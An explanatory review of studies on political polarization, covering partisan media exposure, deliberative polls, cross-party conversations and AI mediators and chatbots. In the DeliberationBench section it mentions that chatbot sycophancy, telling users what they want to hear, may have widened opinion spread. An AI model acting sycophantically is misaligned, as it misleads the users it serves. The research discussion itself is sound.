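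When users saw fewer like-minded posts, they reacted to or commented on a larger share of those that remained, and a smaller share of the opposing ones. A ranker that learned from this behavior would probably start showing more like-minded posts again. Nyhan and colleagues add that opinions may be especially hard to move during a presidential campaign, and that a three-month experiment cannot measure the effect of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons, they did not test showing users more like-minded content, which might still increase polarization even though showing less did not reduce it.

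### The backfire effect in factual corrections

Brendan Nyhan had earlier helped to make backfire a common fear. In four experiments in 2005 and 2006, Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave people mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim. Some versions added a correction. The researchers then asked how strongly people agreed with the false belief on a five-point scale, and fitted this equation:

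belief = β₀ + β₁ × correction + β₂ × ideology + β₃ × correction × ideology + β₄ × knowledge

The effect of a correction on a person is β₁ + β₃ × ideology. Suppose ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), β₁ is −0.3 and β₃ is 0.2. The correction then reduces the false belief by 0.9 points among the most liberal people and by 0.3 among centrists, but increases it by 0.3 among the most conservative. Nyhan and Reifler called such an increase a *backfire effect*. They suggested that people mentally argue against unwelcome information and may end up with more reasons for their belief than they had before.

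In the most famous case, 34% of conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims thought that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the American invasion. Among conservatives who also read a refutation, 64% thought that Iraq had had the weapons, according to a Washington Post article that Nyhan reproduces in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. The effect was not stable even in the original paper. Nyhan and Reifler expected people to accept corrections more readily once a belief was widely discredited, and they reported evidence of this when they tested the Iraq belief again.

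Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested many more corrections. Their early results covered 8,100 people and 36 topics, and Poynter (2016) reported that only the correction about Iraqi weapons had backfired. That backfire disappeared when Wood and Porter worded the correction more simply. The finished project covered more than 10,000 people and 52 topics. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections moved liberals significantly toward the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%.

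This does not contradict the Twitter result, because people can accept a fact and keep their opinion. Facts can influence opinions on policy, but not dependably. In one experiment that Nyhan and Reifler review, researchers gave residents of Illinois facts about welfare, and their views on welfare policy did not change. In another, college students did change their views after guessing how much of the national budget goes to welfare and immediately learning the real figure.

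Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock tested opinions more directly in three experiments on contentious issues. They found that people did not become more extreme after reading information against their views. Casas and colleagues quote their conclusion that backfire effects "are the exception, not the rule" and reach the same conclusion themselves. They also describe a field experiment in which Guess and others asked people to make Fox News or the liberal HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month, which also had no polarizing effect. Most researchers who have run large tests since 2018 expect little or no backfire on average, but an average near zero does not rule out backfire in some people or in response to some kinds of message.

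### Turkey, and a study of perceived hostility

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States. *Polarization and Exposure to Counter-Attitudinal Media in a Nondemocracy* (Akbiyik, Bowles and colleagues, 2023) is one large exception. The researchers recruited 3,851 people in Turkey, where the governing party, the AKP, has tightened its control over the press, and assigned many of them to an outlet from the opposing political side for seven months. Participants followed the outlet on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app, and could earn money in monthly quizzes about its articles.

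Within three months, opponents of the government who received pro-government news viewed the governing AKP more negatively than the comparison group did. By the end of the study, however, they viewed it more positively and were more willing to vote for it. Government supporters who received opposition news came to view the opposition more positively, but seemed unsure whom to vote for. Both groups were more open to people on the other side partway through the study, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Political attitudes changed mainly among moderate partisans, while a system meant to reduce polarization would presumably need to reach committed partisans too.

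The Turkish result also has a downside. People assigned to pro-government outlets came to rate Turkish democracy more highly, although the country had recently made it possible to imprison journalists for what the government calls disinformation. Their opinions moved closer to those of the other camp, which counts as an improvement on issue polarization, but successful propaganda could produce the same change.

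In a 2026 study in *Political Psychology*, Muhammad Ehab Rasul and colleagues examined a different outcome, how much people think the other side dislikes them, which Americans in both parties greatly overestimate. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides*, reports that people who consumed more news from the other group felt more connected to it, and that those who felt more connected assumed it viewed them more favorably. This is a correlation, and it could arise solely because people who already feel some connection with their opponents are probably more willing to read their news. The nearest experimental evidence is discouraging. In the experiment by Casas and colleagues, reading the other side's sites did not change whether people thought the opposing party wanted to harm the country.

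### What could explain the mixed results

| Experiment | Dose | Effect on political opinions | Effect on feelings toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 reposts a day for a month | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative, Democrats no clear change | Not a main outcome |
| Levy | Up to four outlets in the Facebook feed for about two months | No clear change | Thermometer gap 0.58 points smaller |
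| Casas and colleagues | Six articles in 12 days | No hardening | No clear change toward the other party |
| Broockman and Kalla | About 23 hours of CNN in four weeks | More moderate on topics CNN covered, gone two months later | No clear change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts for three months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Akbiyik and colleagues | An opposing outlet for seven months | Softer by the end, after an early backlash against the AKP | Warmer at first, no difference by the end |

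Separating opinions from feelings resolves some of the disagreement. Levy found an improvement in feelings, which does not conflict with the Twitter result because that result concerned opinions. But the Twitter experiment's result on opinions still differs from those of the other American experiments.

Party cannot explain why the results differ. Bail and colleagues had predicted that conservatives would be more prone to backfire, but the Fox viewers were more conservative than most Republicans, and watching CNN moderated their opinions. The amount of exposure does not explain the difference either, since the Fox viewers had by far the most. Extreme sources seem an unlikely cause of backfire, because reading Breitbart and Mother Jones did not generally harden people's views. Participants were paid in the experiments with Twitter accounts, partisan sites and CNN, yet the three results differed.

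Differences in the kind of message fit the pattern better. Most of the other experiments used articles or programs from news outlets, which often contain facts that the audience has not heard. The Twitter accounts reposted short messages, many from politicians and advocates. A Republican may learn little from a Democratic senator's attack on Republicans and still take it as an insult, which is the situation that repulsion models describe. But the accounts also reposted messages from media organizations. The explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments varied the source while keeping the topic and the amount of exposure the same.

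Timing may also matter. In Turkey, an early backlash had reversed by the seventh month, so a one-month experiment could detect only the backlash. But the Fox viewers showed no backlash after four weeks, and Levy's participants showed none after two months.

The Twitter result may also be partly due to chance. The low end of its interval is 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and a true effect that small would be hard to distinguish from the null results elsewhere. None of the later experiments in the table repeated its design, so they don't show whether the hardening would recur.

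Adding ordinary news from the other side will probably barely change opinions on policy, and may reduce hostility by a fraction of a point on the feeling thermometer. There is no comparable basis for predicting the effect of adding posts by the other side's politicians, and a ranker that selects opposing content by political leaning alone would include both the news and the posts.

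## Deliberative polls and cross-party conversation

In the exposure experiments, people read or watched material from the other side by themselves, and nobody responded to them. A deliberative poll brings people together with ordinary members of the other party for several days. Participants' opinions and feelings change far more than in the exposure experiments, but in the best-studied poll most of the change had faded within a year.

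### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures what a cross-section of the public thinks about an issue after studying and discussing it. America in One Room, the poll held in Dallas from September 19 to 22, 2019, followed these steps, as Fishkin and colleagues describe them:

1. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of registered voters and surveyed them before they had seen any material.
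2. An advisory committee with opposing views checked the briefings, which gave the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. The briefings did not say which party or candidate supported a proposal.
3. The organizers randomly divided participants into groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Trained moderators covered the arguments on both sides and kept their own opinions to themselves.
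4. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other, and could send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers.
5. Just before leaving, participants answered the original questionnaire again in private.

The groups did not vote or look for a consensus, so nobody had to take a public position. In all, 523 people completed the process. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times but received no briefings and joined no discussions.

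### What changed in Dallas

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 as extremely polarized, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. Over the weekend, the parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, or 20 when compared with changes in the control group.

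They call depolarization *one-sided* if one party's average moves toward the midpoint, or past it, while the other's does not move significantly toward it. They call it *two-sided* if the averages move closer together or end up on the same side. Their summary lists 21 one-sided cases and five two-sided ones, but they use the terms loosely, and their discussion of individual issues describes at least 12 cases as two-sided. One-sided depolarization doesn't even require the parties to get closer. On the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, Democrats' support slipped slightly toward the midpoint, but Republicans' opposition grew by more and the gap widened. The averages are more informative than the labels:

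| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Tax the wealth of the richest | 8.16 → 7.33 | 3.83 → 3.91 | 4.33 → 3.42 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

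On 19 of the 26 proposals, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, even if only slightly. They moved toward each other on six, but the movement was never statistically significant for both parties. More often, one party moved much further than the other in the same direction, such as toward accepting refugees or away from the savings bond.

People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to those at the other extreme on all 26 proposals. Some convergence was likely anyway, because people at either end of the scale can only stay put or move inward, but it was significantly larger than in the control group on every proposal.

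Democrats' feeling-thermometer rating of the Republican Party also rose, from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of the Democratic Party rose from 20.2 to 34.6. The controls' ratings fell by less than a point. Relative to controls, the thermometer gap narrowed by 10.1 points among Democrats and 15.4 among Republicans, about seven and ten times the 1.48 points in the six-month feed trial. Nearly all of the narrowing came from warmer ratings of the other party rather than cooler ratings of their own.

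The people with the most extreme opinions seemed to warm the most. Republicans who had given extreme answers on at least 16 of the polarized proposals went from 5 to 29 degrees, though there were only ten of them. Some of the pattern may be a statistical artifact, because people who start near zero have more room to rise and Fishkin and colleagues did not compare these subgroups with similar controls.

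### Who came, and what the comparison can show

According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), NORC drew a national sample from its survey panel and randomly divided it into two parts. In one part, 1,101 people completed the first questionnaire and served as controls, and 844 of them answered again after the event. In the other, 2,741 people completed the first questionnaire, and the organizers assembled 526 participants from those willing to come. The control group was therefore not a simple random half of the people who might have gone to Dallas.

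The researchers divided people at random but compared the controls with only the minority of the other group who attended, so the random division didn't ensure that the people compared were similar. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that controls were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school and began with slightly more conservative policy views. But controls and participants were about equally likely to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, so participants don't appear to have been unusually open-minded.

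To adjust for different starting points, the researchers subtract the controls' change from the participants' change. For Democrats' rating of the Republican Party:

13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76

This estimate is correct if participants would have changed as little as the controls had they stayed at home. That is plausible, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have warmed one group of voters by 13 points in a few weeks but not the other. Self-selection is therefore a weak explanation for the change among participants. It is a much more serious problem for predicting how people who would have refused the invitation might respond.

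The attention participants received could account for some of the change. They flew to a resort, questioned presidential candidates and took part in an event that attracted the news media, while the control group filled in questionnaires. A second control group that spent a similar weekend on another subject could have shown how much of the change came from the attention.

Social pressure is another possible explanation. The private questionnaires should have reduced it, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. But participants answered immediately after spending days with the same people, and could probably guess what the organizers hoped to find. A British experiment shows that even a brief encounter with a stranger can create such pressure. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK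 voters* (de Jong, 2024) reports that Conservative voters expressed more moderate opinions when they knew a Labour voter was about to see their answers than in an earlier private survey, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. Labour voters showed no such shift.

### Ten months and a year later

The researchers surveyed both groups from the Dallas study again in July 2020, in October 2020 and after the November election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

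| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

By July, participants had kept less than a third of their shift on immigration. Health care was the only area where most of the change remained, and the overall difference appeared to vanish when the researchers compared participants with controls. Warmth toward the other party had faded too. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the fading to a bitter election campaign and to participants' return to their usual friends and media. They argue that it does not matter when a government wants the public's considered advice on a policy, but accept that it is a problem for anyone hoping to make society more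 deliberative.

The gains in political engagement lasted longer. In the 2020 surveys, participants were more likely than controls to believe that their political opinions were worth listening to, knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress, and followed the campaign more closely. In October, 91% of participants intended to vote for one of the two main presidential candidates, compared with 86% of controls.

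Their choice of candidate differed much more, with Joe Biden leading Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. Some of this difference probably existed before the event, because participants started out more liberal. The researchers therefore used the controls to build a model that predicted votes from people's characteristics before the event, including their party and their opinion of each candidate. The model underestimated support for Biden mainly among participants whose policy scores were between 3 and 5, which suggests that attending affected some votes.

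The researchers also estimated that participants' shift to the left over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points. His share was 15 points higher among participants than among controls, so most of the difference remains unexplained. If an AI system meant to reduce hostility had a similar effect, its operator would have changed how people vote, which is a serious side effect whichever candidate gains.

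### Later polls

A 2021 poll on climate and energy brought together 962 participants to discuss 72 questions, according to the Stanford Woods Institute. Euronews' *Can talking about climate change help us to agree on solutions?* (2021) reports that people of all backgrounds moved toward supporting climate action on almost all of the questions. As in Dallas, people mostly moved in the same direction rather than toward the middle.

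Two other polls asked about satisfaction with democracy. NORC's *America in One Room* describes a 2023 poll in which 582 registered voters discussed democratic reform online. Stanford FSI's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that their dissatisfaction with democracy fell by 18 points to 54%, falling 11 points among Democrats and 31 among Republicans. In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), their dissatisfaction fell from 75% to 54%, falling 24 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. In each poll, dissatisfaction fell more in the party that did not hold the presidency.

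Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* adds that the share of participants who said they respected opposing viewpoints rose from 72% to 91%. In the same announcement, Fishkin says that Pennsylvanians "consistently depolarized" on divisive issues, but the detailed results are less consistent. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 42% to 72% among Republicans and from 30% to 69% among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 12 points to 3. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers also rose in both parties, from 9% to 29% among Republicans and from 41% to 69% among Democrats, but the gap widened from 32 points to 40. On grants for rural hospitals to hire staff, the gap grew from 6 points to 25.

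In Dallas, the parties' average ratings of a similar visa proposal had moved closer together. The two polls measured support differently, and 175 participants are too few for precise estimates by party, so the difference in results may not be meaningful. Still, support for a proposal can rise in both parties without the gap between them narrowing.

### Conversations between two people

A deliberative poll combines so many elements that researchers cannot tell from its results which ones matter. Experiments with pairs of strangers use far fewer. For *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) arranged video calls between Democrats and Republicans. In their first study, 478 people spent about 12 minutes describing their perfect day to a supporter of the other party, but the researchers told only some of them their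 partner's party. Those who were told rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer than those who were not.

After three months, the difference had disappeared. Even right after the call, it did not extend to any of nine outcomes related to democracy, such as supporting bipartisan legislation or refusing to vote for a candidate of one's own party who violated democratic norms. Friendlier feelings toward opponents may therefore do little to reduce the political problems that people often blame on hostility.

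A second study, with 338 people, varied the topic. The perfect-day conversation again increased warmth, this time by 0.41 SD. Warmth did not change significantly when pairs discussed what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the other one. People who talked about their own party's strengths felt less listened to. Discussing the other party's flaws did not increase hostility, and it made people think cross-party conversation was more important.

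In de Jong's experiment, 582 British Labour and Conservative voters chatted by text in pairs for ten minutes about immigration or redistribution, with no moderator or advice. Each person could see the other's party and opinion throughout. Sympathy for the other party's supporters rose by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale, or 0.43 SD, but opinions on the issue did not change significantly.

Partners could be up to four steps apart on the opinion scale, and each step reduced the gain in sympathy by about 0.32 points. Partners were matched at random, so this comparison is sound, though the result is only just statistically significant. Sympathy did not rise in the roughly one quarter of chats where partners expressed only disagreement. Two to three weeks later, the overall gain in sympathy had faded, but participants were still more willing to discuss politics with opponents.

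### Why discussion works, and for whom

Fishkin and colleagues offer three explanations for the Dallas results. People try harder to be accurate when they have to give reasons to others, balanced briefings supply arguments they had not considered, and cooperating on equal terms makes them like their opponents more. The researchers also argue that information alone would not have been enough, because people who received only information in earlier deliberative polls changed their opinions little or not at all.

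Information alone can change opinions more than this suggests. Fishkin and colleagues expected it to backfire among partisans, but large studies have rarely found that it does. The Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN for a month changed several opinions without any organized discussion, although their experience was very different from receiving a briefing booklet.

Contact is the best-supported of the three explanations, at least for the change in feelings. Short conversations made people warmer toward the other side without briefings, moderators or a shared task. They generally didn't change policy opinions, so the change of opinion in Dallas probably required something else too, such as the arguments.

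The explanation based on new arguments has a weakness, however. If each party had previously heard mainly its own side's arguments, balanced briefings should have drawn the parties toward each other, but both parties usually moved in the same direction. In four of the five issue areas, participants as a whole moved further in the liberal direction they already leaned, as group polarization would predict. On the economy they moved the other way, so group polarization cannot explain all the results either. Participants may have found one side's case stronger on each issue, or the briefings and discussions may have unintentionally favored a side. Researchers could test the second possibility by giving different groups briefings from different committees. The role of participants' motivation to be accurate is harder to judge because the researchers inferred it from the event's design instead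 of measuring it.

A common objection is that deliberation works only under conditions that ordinary politics doesn't provide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the Pennsylvania event a very controlled environment. WHYY's *Gov. Shapiro visits Philly to kick off ‘deliberative polling’ experiment* reports that the organizers covered travel and hotel costs and paid participants for their time, and that critics consider the method expensive and slow.

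The conversation experiments answer part of this objection, because people in them warmed to opponents without any of these arrangements. But warmth did not clearly rise when pairs discussed their party loyalties, or when they did nothing but disagree. In Dallas, it rose after days of discussion about contested policies. Moderators, briefings without party labels, or more time may explain why disagreement did not prevent this. None of these studies compared the same discussion with and without a moderator, so they cannot show how much an automated moderator would need to do.

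The dependence on willing participants is harder to overcome. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to their first study, but only 986 entered the online conversation room, and some of those never started a conversation, leaving 478. In the second study, people assigned to discuss the other party's flaws were less likely to begin a conversation than the comparison group. De Jong invited only people who had already agreed to return for an anonymous discussion.

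Many people may still be willing to take part in cross-party conversations. Before the 2021 Dutch election, the chat platform later used in the British experiment was open to the public and received about 334,000 visits in five weeks. But visitors stayed for three minutes on average, and not all of them found a partner. An AI system that offered cross-party conversations could reach a large audience in the same way, but the experiments do not show how it would affect people who decline the offer. Those people may include many of the most hostile.

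## AI systems as moderators, mediators and conversation partners

Deliberative polls are expensive partly because every small group needs a trained moderator. An AI system can moderate the group, write the compromise text in place of a human mediator, or replace the other participants. These roles allow different amounts of contact between people who disagree. With an AI moderator, they still see and hear each other; with an AI mediator, they read a statement that merges their views; and with a chatbot, they have no contact with each other.

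### An automated moderator

Researchers at Stanford built an online platform on which groups of about ten people talk by video without a human moderator. The software keeps a queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds. It prompts people who are not taking part, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and leads the group through an agenda of proposals with opening arguments for and against each. It also helps the group choose two questions for experts. The platform polls the members on whether they have covered both sides of a proposal and can move on, instead of deciding for them.

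The platform ran all 104 small groups in the 2021 poll on climate and energy. A control group, a separate random sample of 661 people, answered essentially the same questionnaire without deliberating. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions. The organizers classed 27 of the questions as extremely polarized, using a looser definition than in Dallas. Opinion on 22 of these changed significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

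The organizers conclude that automated moderation can produce the kind of depolarization they had found in face-to-face discussions in Dallas. The results point the same way, but they can't show which format works better. The main Dallas figure counts proposals on which the parties' averages moved closer, while the climate poll's figure counts changes of opinion, which don't necessarily narrow the gap between parties. Only nine of the climate questions met the Dallas definition of polarization. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other polls had rated human moderators. To learn how much the moderator contributes, researchers would need to give the same briefings and expert panels to groups with a human moderator, groups using the platform and groups with neither.

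The climate poll may have increased partisan sorting. Shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked participants and controls which party should control Congress. Among people who considered climate the most important issue for their vote, participants were about 10% more likely than controls to favor the Democrats. Among people who did not consider it important, participants were 23% less likely than controls to favor them. The researchers welcome this as a sign that participants voted according to their policy views, but it also means that people who differ over climate change ended up further apart in their choice of party. This evidence is weaker than a simple randomized comparison because the researchers measured the importance of climate after the deliberation, which could have changed it.

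### The Habermas Machine

Language models can also work on what participants write to each other. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had one suggest calmer wordings to people arguing about politics online. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, went further and removed the direct exchange altogether. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It deals with each person privately and then proposes a text that everyone might accept:

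1. About five people each write a short private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts that the group will see. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
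5. Each member privately criticizes the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings. One voting rule that suits this purpose is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose the system predicts these rankings of drafts A, B and C:

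- Two people prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two people prefer C to B and B to A.
- One person prefers B to A and A to C.

Only one person ranks B first, but B wins because it beats both A and C by three votes to two. An earlier version of the system added up predicted scores instead. Adding scores requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and may reward participants who exaggerate theirs.

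Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator, with training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

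A group can like a statement without anyone changing their mind, so the researchers also asked participants for their own positions before and after. They defined *group agreement* as the difference between the shares of a group on each side. A five-person group scores 60 points if it splits four to one (80 − 20) and 20 points if it splits three to two, so one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points. The average increase was about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

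Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. This suggests that the group statements increased agreement. An AI may not have to write them, since Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence when groups preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

Discussion groups can become more united while the country stays as divided as before. This would happen if half the groups settled on yes and the other half on no. In the main experiments, the majority side grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26%, so groups more often moved in the direction they already leaned, as they do in group polarization. The system still gave minority opinions a weight of 29% in its first statements, which matched their share of the group, and 36% in its revised statements, according to the researchers' analysis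 of the texts.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum rules rose from a minority of 39% to a narrow majority of 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. All these surveys measured positions on policy immediately before and after the sessions, so they don't show whether the changes lasted or whether participants came to like their opponents more.

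### Objections to mediated agreement

Some critics reject agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be structured to produce consensus. It also summarizes Palomo Hernández's point that the choice of training data, optimization target and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. For example, the Schulze method can select a draft that a bare majority prefers to each alternative, while a rule that considered only the least satisfied member could select a different one.

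Another concern is the loss of human contact. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, holds that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that their method sacrifices some of that side. Participants may be more honest when they deal only with a machine, because nobody judges them, but they have little chance to build trust or empathy. This is a serious loss for affective polarization, because contact is the best-supported explanation of why people warm to each other in human conversations.

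The system may also work less well for large groups. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that with many participants, optimizing for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether the model had invented any of the opinions in a summary of 1,000. The researchers propose seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, producing a statement of common ground at each table, and merging the statements ten at a time until one remains. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, but the proposal still needs testing.

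Another limit is that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. Delegation would save people time, but the representatives could reach agreement without changing the views of the people they represent, in which case polarization among those people would not fall.

### Conversations with ordinary chatbots

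General-purpose chatbots also discuss politics, although they weren't built to mediate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking with one changes opinions the way a deliberative poll does. It used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half of the 12 topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, benefits, voting, and climate and energy.

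The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest discussed travel with it. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The political conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

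On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. Proposals that had gained more support in a poll also tended to gain more after the chatbot conversations, and this association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots. There was no such association among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much more than others.

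The conversations did not bring people closer together, however. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinion had fallen by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and by 0.10 on the others. The rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. Still, a fall as large as the one in the polls is very unlikely. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but showed no clear change after the conversations (estimate: +0.03).

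The average opinion can move as it does in a poll while the population spreads out. Here is an invented example with two Republicans and two Democrats:

| | Before | After a deliberative poll | After separate chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Republican | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second Republican | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| First Democrat | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Second Democrat | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average opinion | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
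| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 1.12 | 2.69 |
| Gap between the parties | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The poll halves the gap between the parties, while the chatbot conversations widen it. Average opinion rises by half a point in both cases, so a benchmark that compares only average shifts would score them the same.

All of those conversations could have been good. The two Democrats may have asked sensible questions and learned accurate facts that strengthened their case, while the two Republicans learned just as much and saw no reason to change their views. In a deliberative poll, people read the same briefing and answer each other's arguments, which creates some pressure toward a common view. Separate conversations lack that pressure because each follows one user's interests. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, may also have contributed,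 but they did not test this.

Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to score well on their benchmark. A chatbot could move opinions in the same direction as a poll by different means, so a high score would not show that users had weighed the arguments. A chatbot might also sometimes influence people for the better by moving them the other way, for example with information that the poll's participants never had, and training on the benchmark would penalize this. The polls are also an imperfect standard, since somebody has to choose what goes into the briefings. Their results also go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference between chatbot and poll results individually.

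### Chatbots designed to depolarize

A developer could instead instruct a chatbot to bring people closer together. Walter (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. In his first trial, 811 Americans talked with a chatbot for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. In the treatment group, the chatbot tried to persuade participants to choose the midpoint of a seven-point scale, using one set of fact-checked arguments for liberals and another for conservatives. Walter excluded people who were already at the midpoint.

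Compared with the control group, these participants moved 0.39 points closer to the midpoint. Among them, the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, while the gap in the control group did not change. A month later, the effect on distance from the midpoint was still statistically significant, although *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes it as weaker. Participants did not feel warmer toward people who disagreed with them, but said they understood those people better.

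The first estimate may somewhat overstate what the chatbot adds to an ordinary discussion. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but he instructed it to validate participants' opinions and leave them more confident. The midpoint was not neutral either, because it stood for keeping American support at its current level, a policy people can reasonably oppose.

In a second trial, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a $1 bonus, and with a plain list of the same arguments. All three moved people toward the midpoint, with no significant differences between them. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the movement could be ordinary variation in how people answer a repeated question. If a chatbot persuades no better than a list of arguments, its main advantage is that people enjoy it more, as they did in this trial, and so may be more willing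 to use it.

How a chatbot argues may affect people's feelings toward opponents more than their opinions. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had chatbots argue against participants' most polarized views. Participants' views became less extreme than those of people who had a pleasant chat about something nonpolitical. When the chatbot also acknowledged their views and asked questions, participants felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them than after a blunt argument. They were also more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge and to talk with opponents again.

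Other chatbots have improved people's feelings toward the opposing party by posing as one of its members. Lira Luttges and colleagues ran an experiment with 679 Democrats, some of whom talked with a chatbot posing as a typical Republican. Those Democrats then rated Republicans at 29 on the feeling thermometer, compared with 17 among those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. The researchers credit what the chatbot said more than its friendliness, because it contradicted stereotypes about Republicans far more often than the cats-and-dogs chatbot did. That comparison is weak evidence, since a chatbot talking about pets had little chance to contradict any political stereotype.

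The trials with a published effect size and a follow-up suggest that changes in feeling fade quickly:

| Trial | Conversation | Effect right afterwards | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, final study | Five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican | Warmth toward Republicans 9.75 points higher | 1.03 points after a week, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to four exchanges with an agreeing chatbot posing as a member of the other party | Thermometer gap 5.29 points smaller | No clear difference after at least four weeks |
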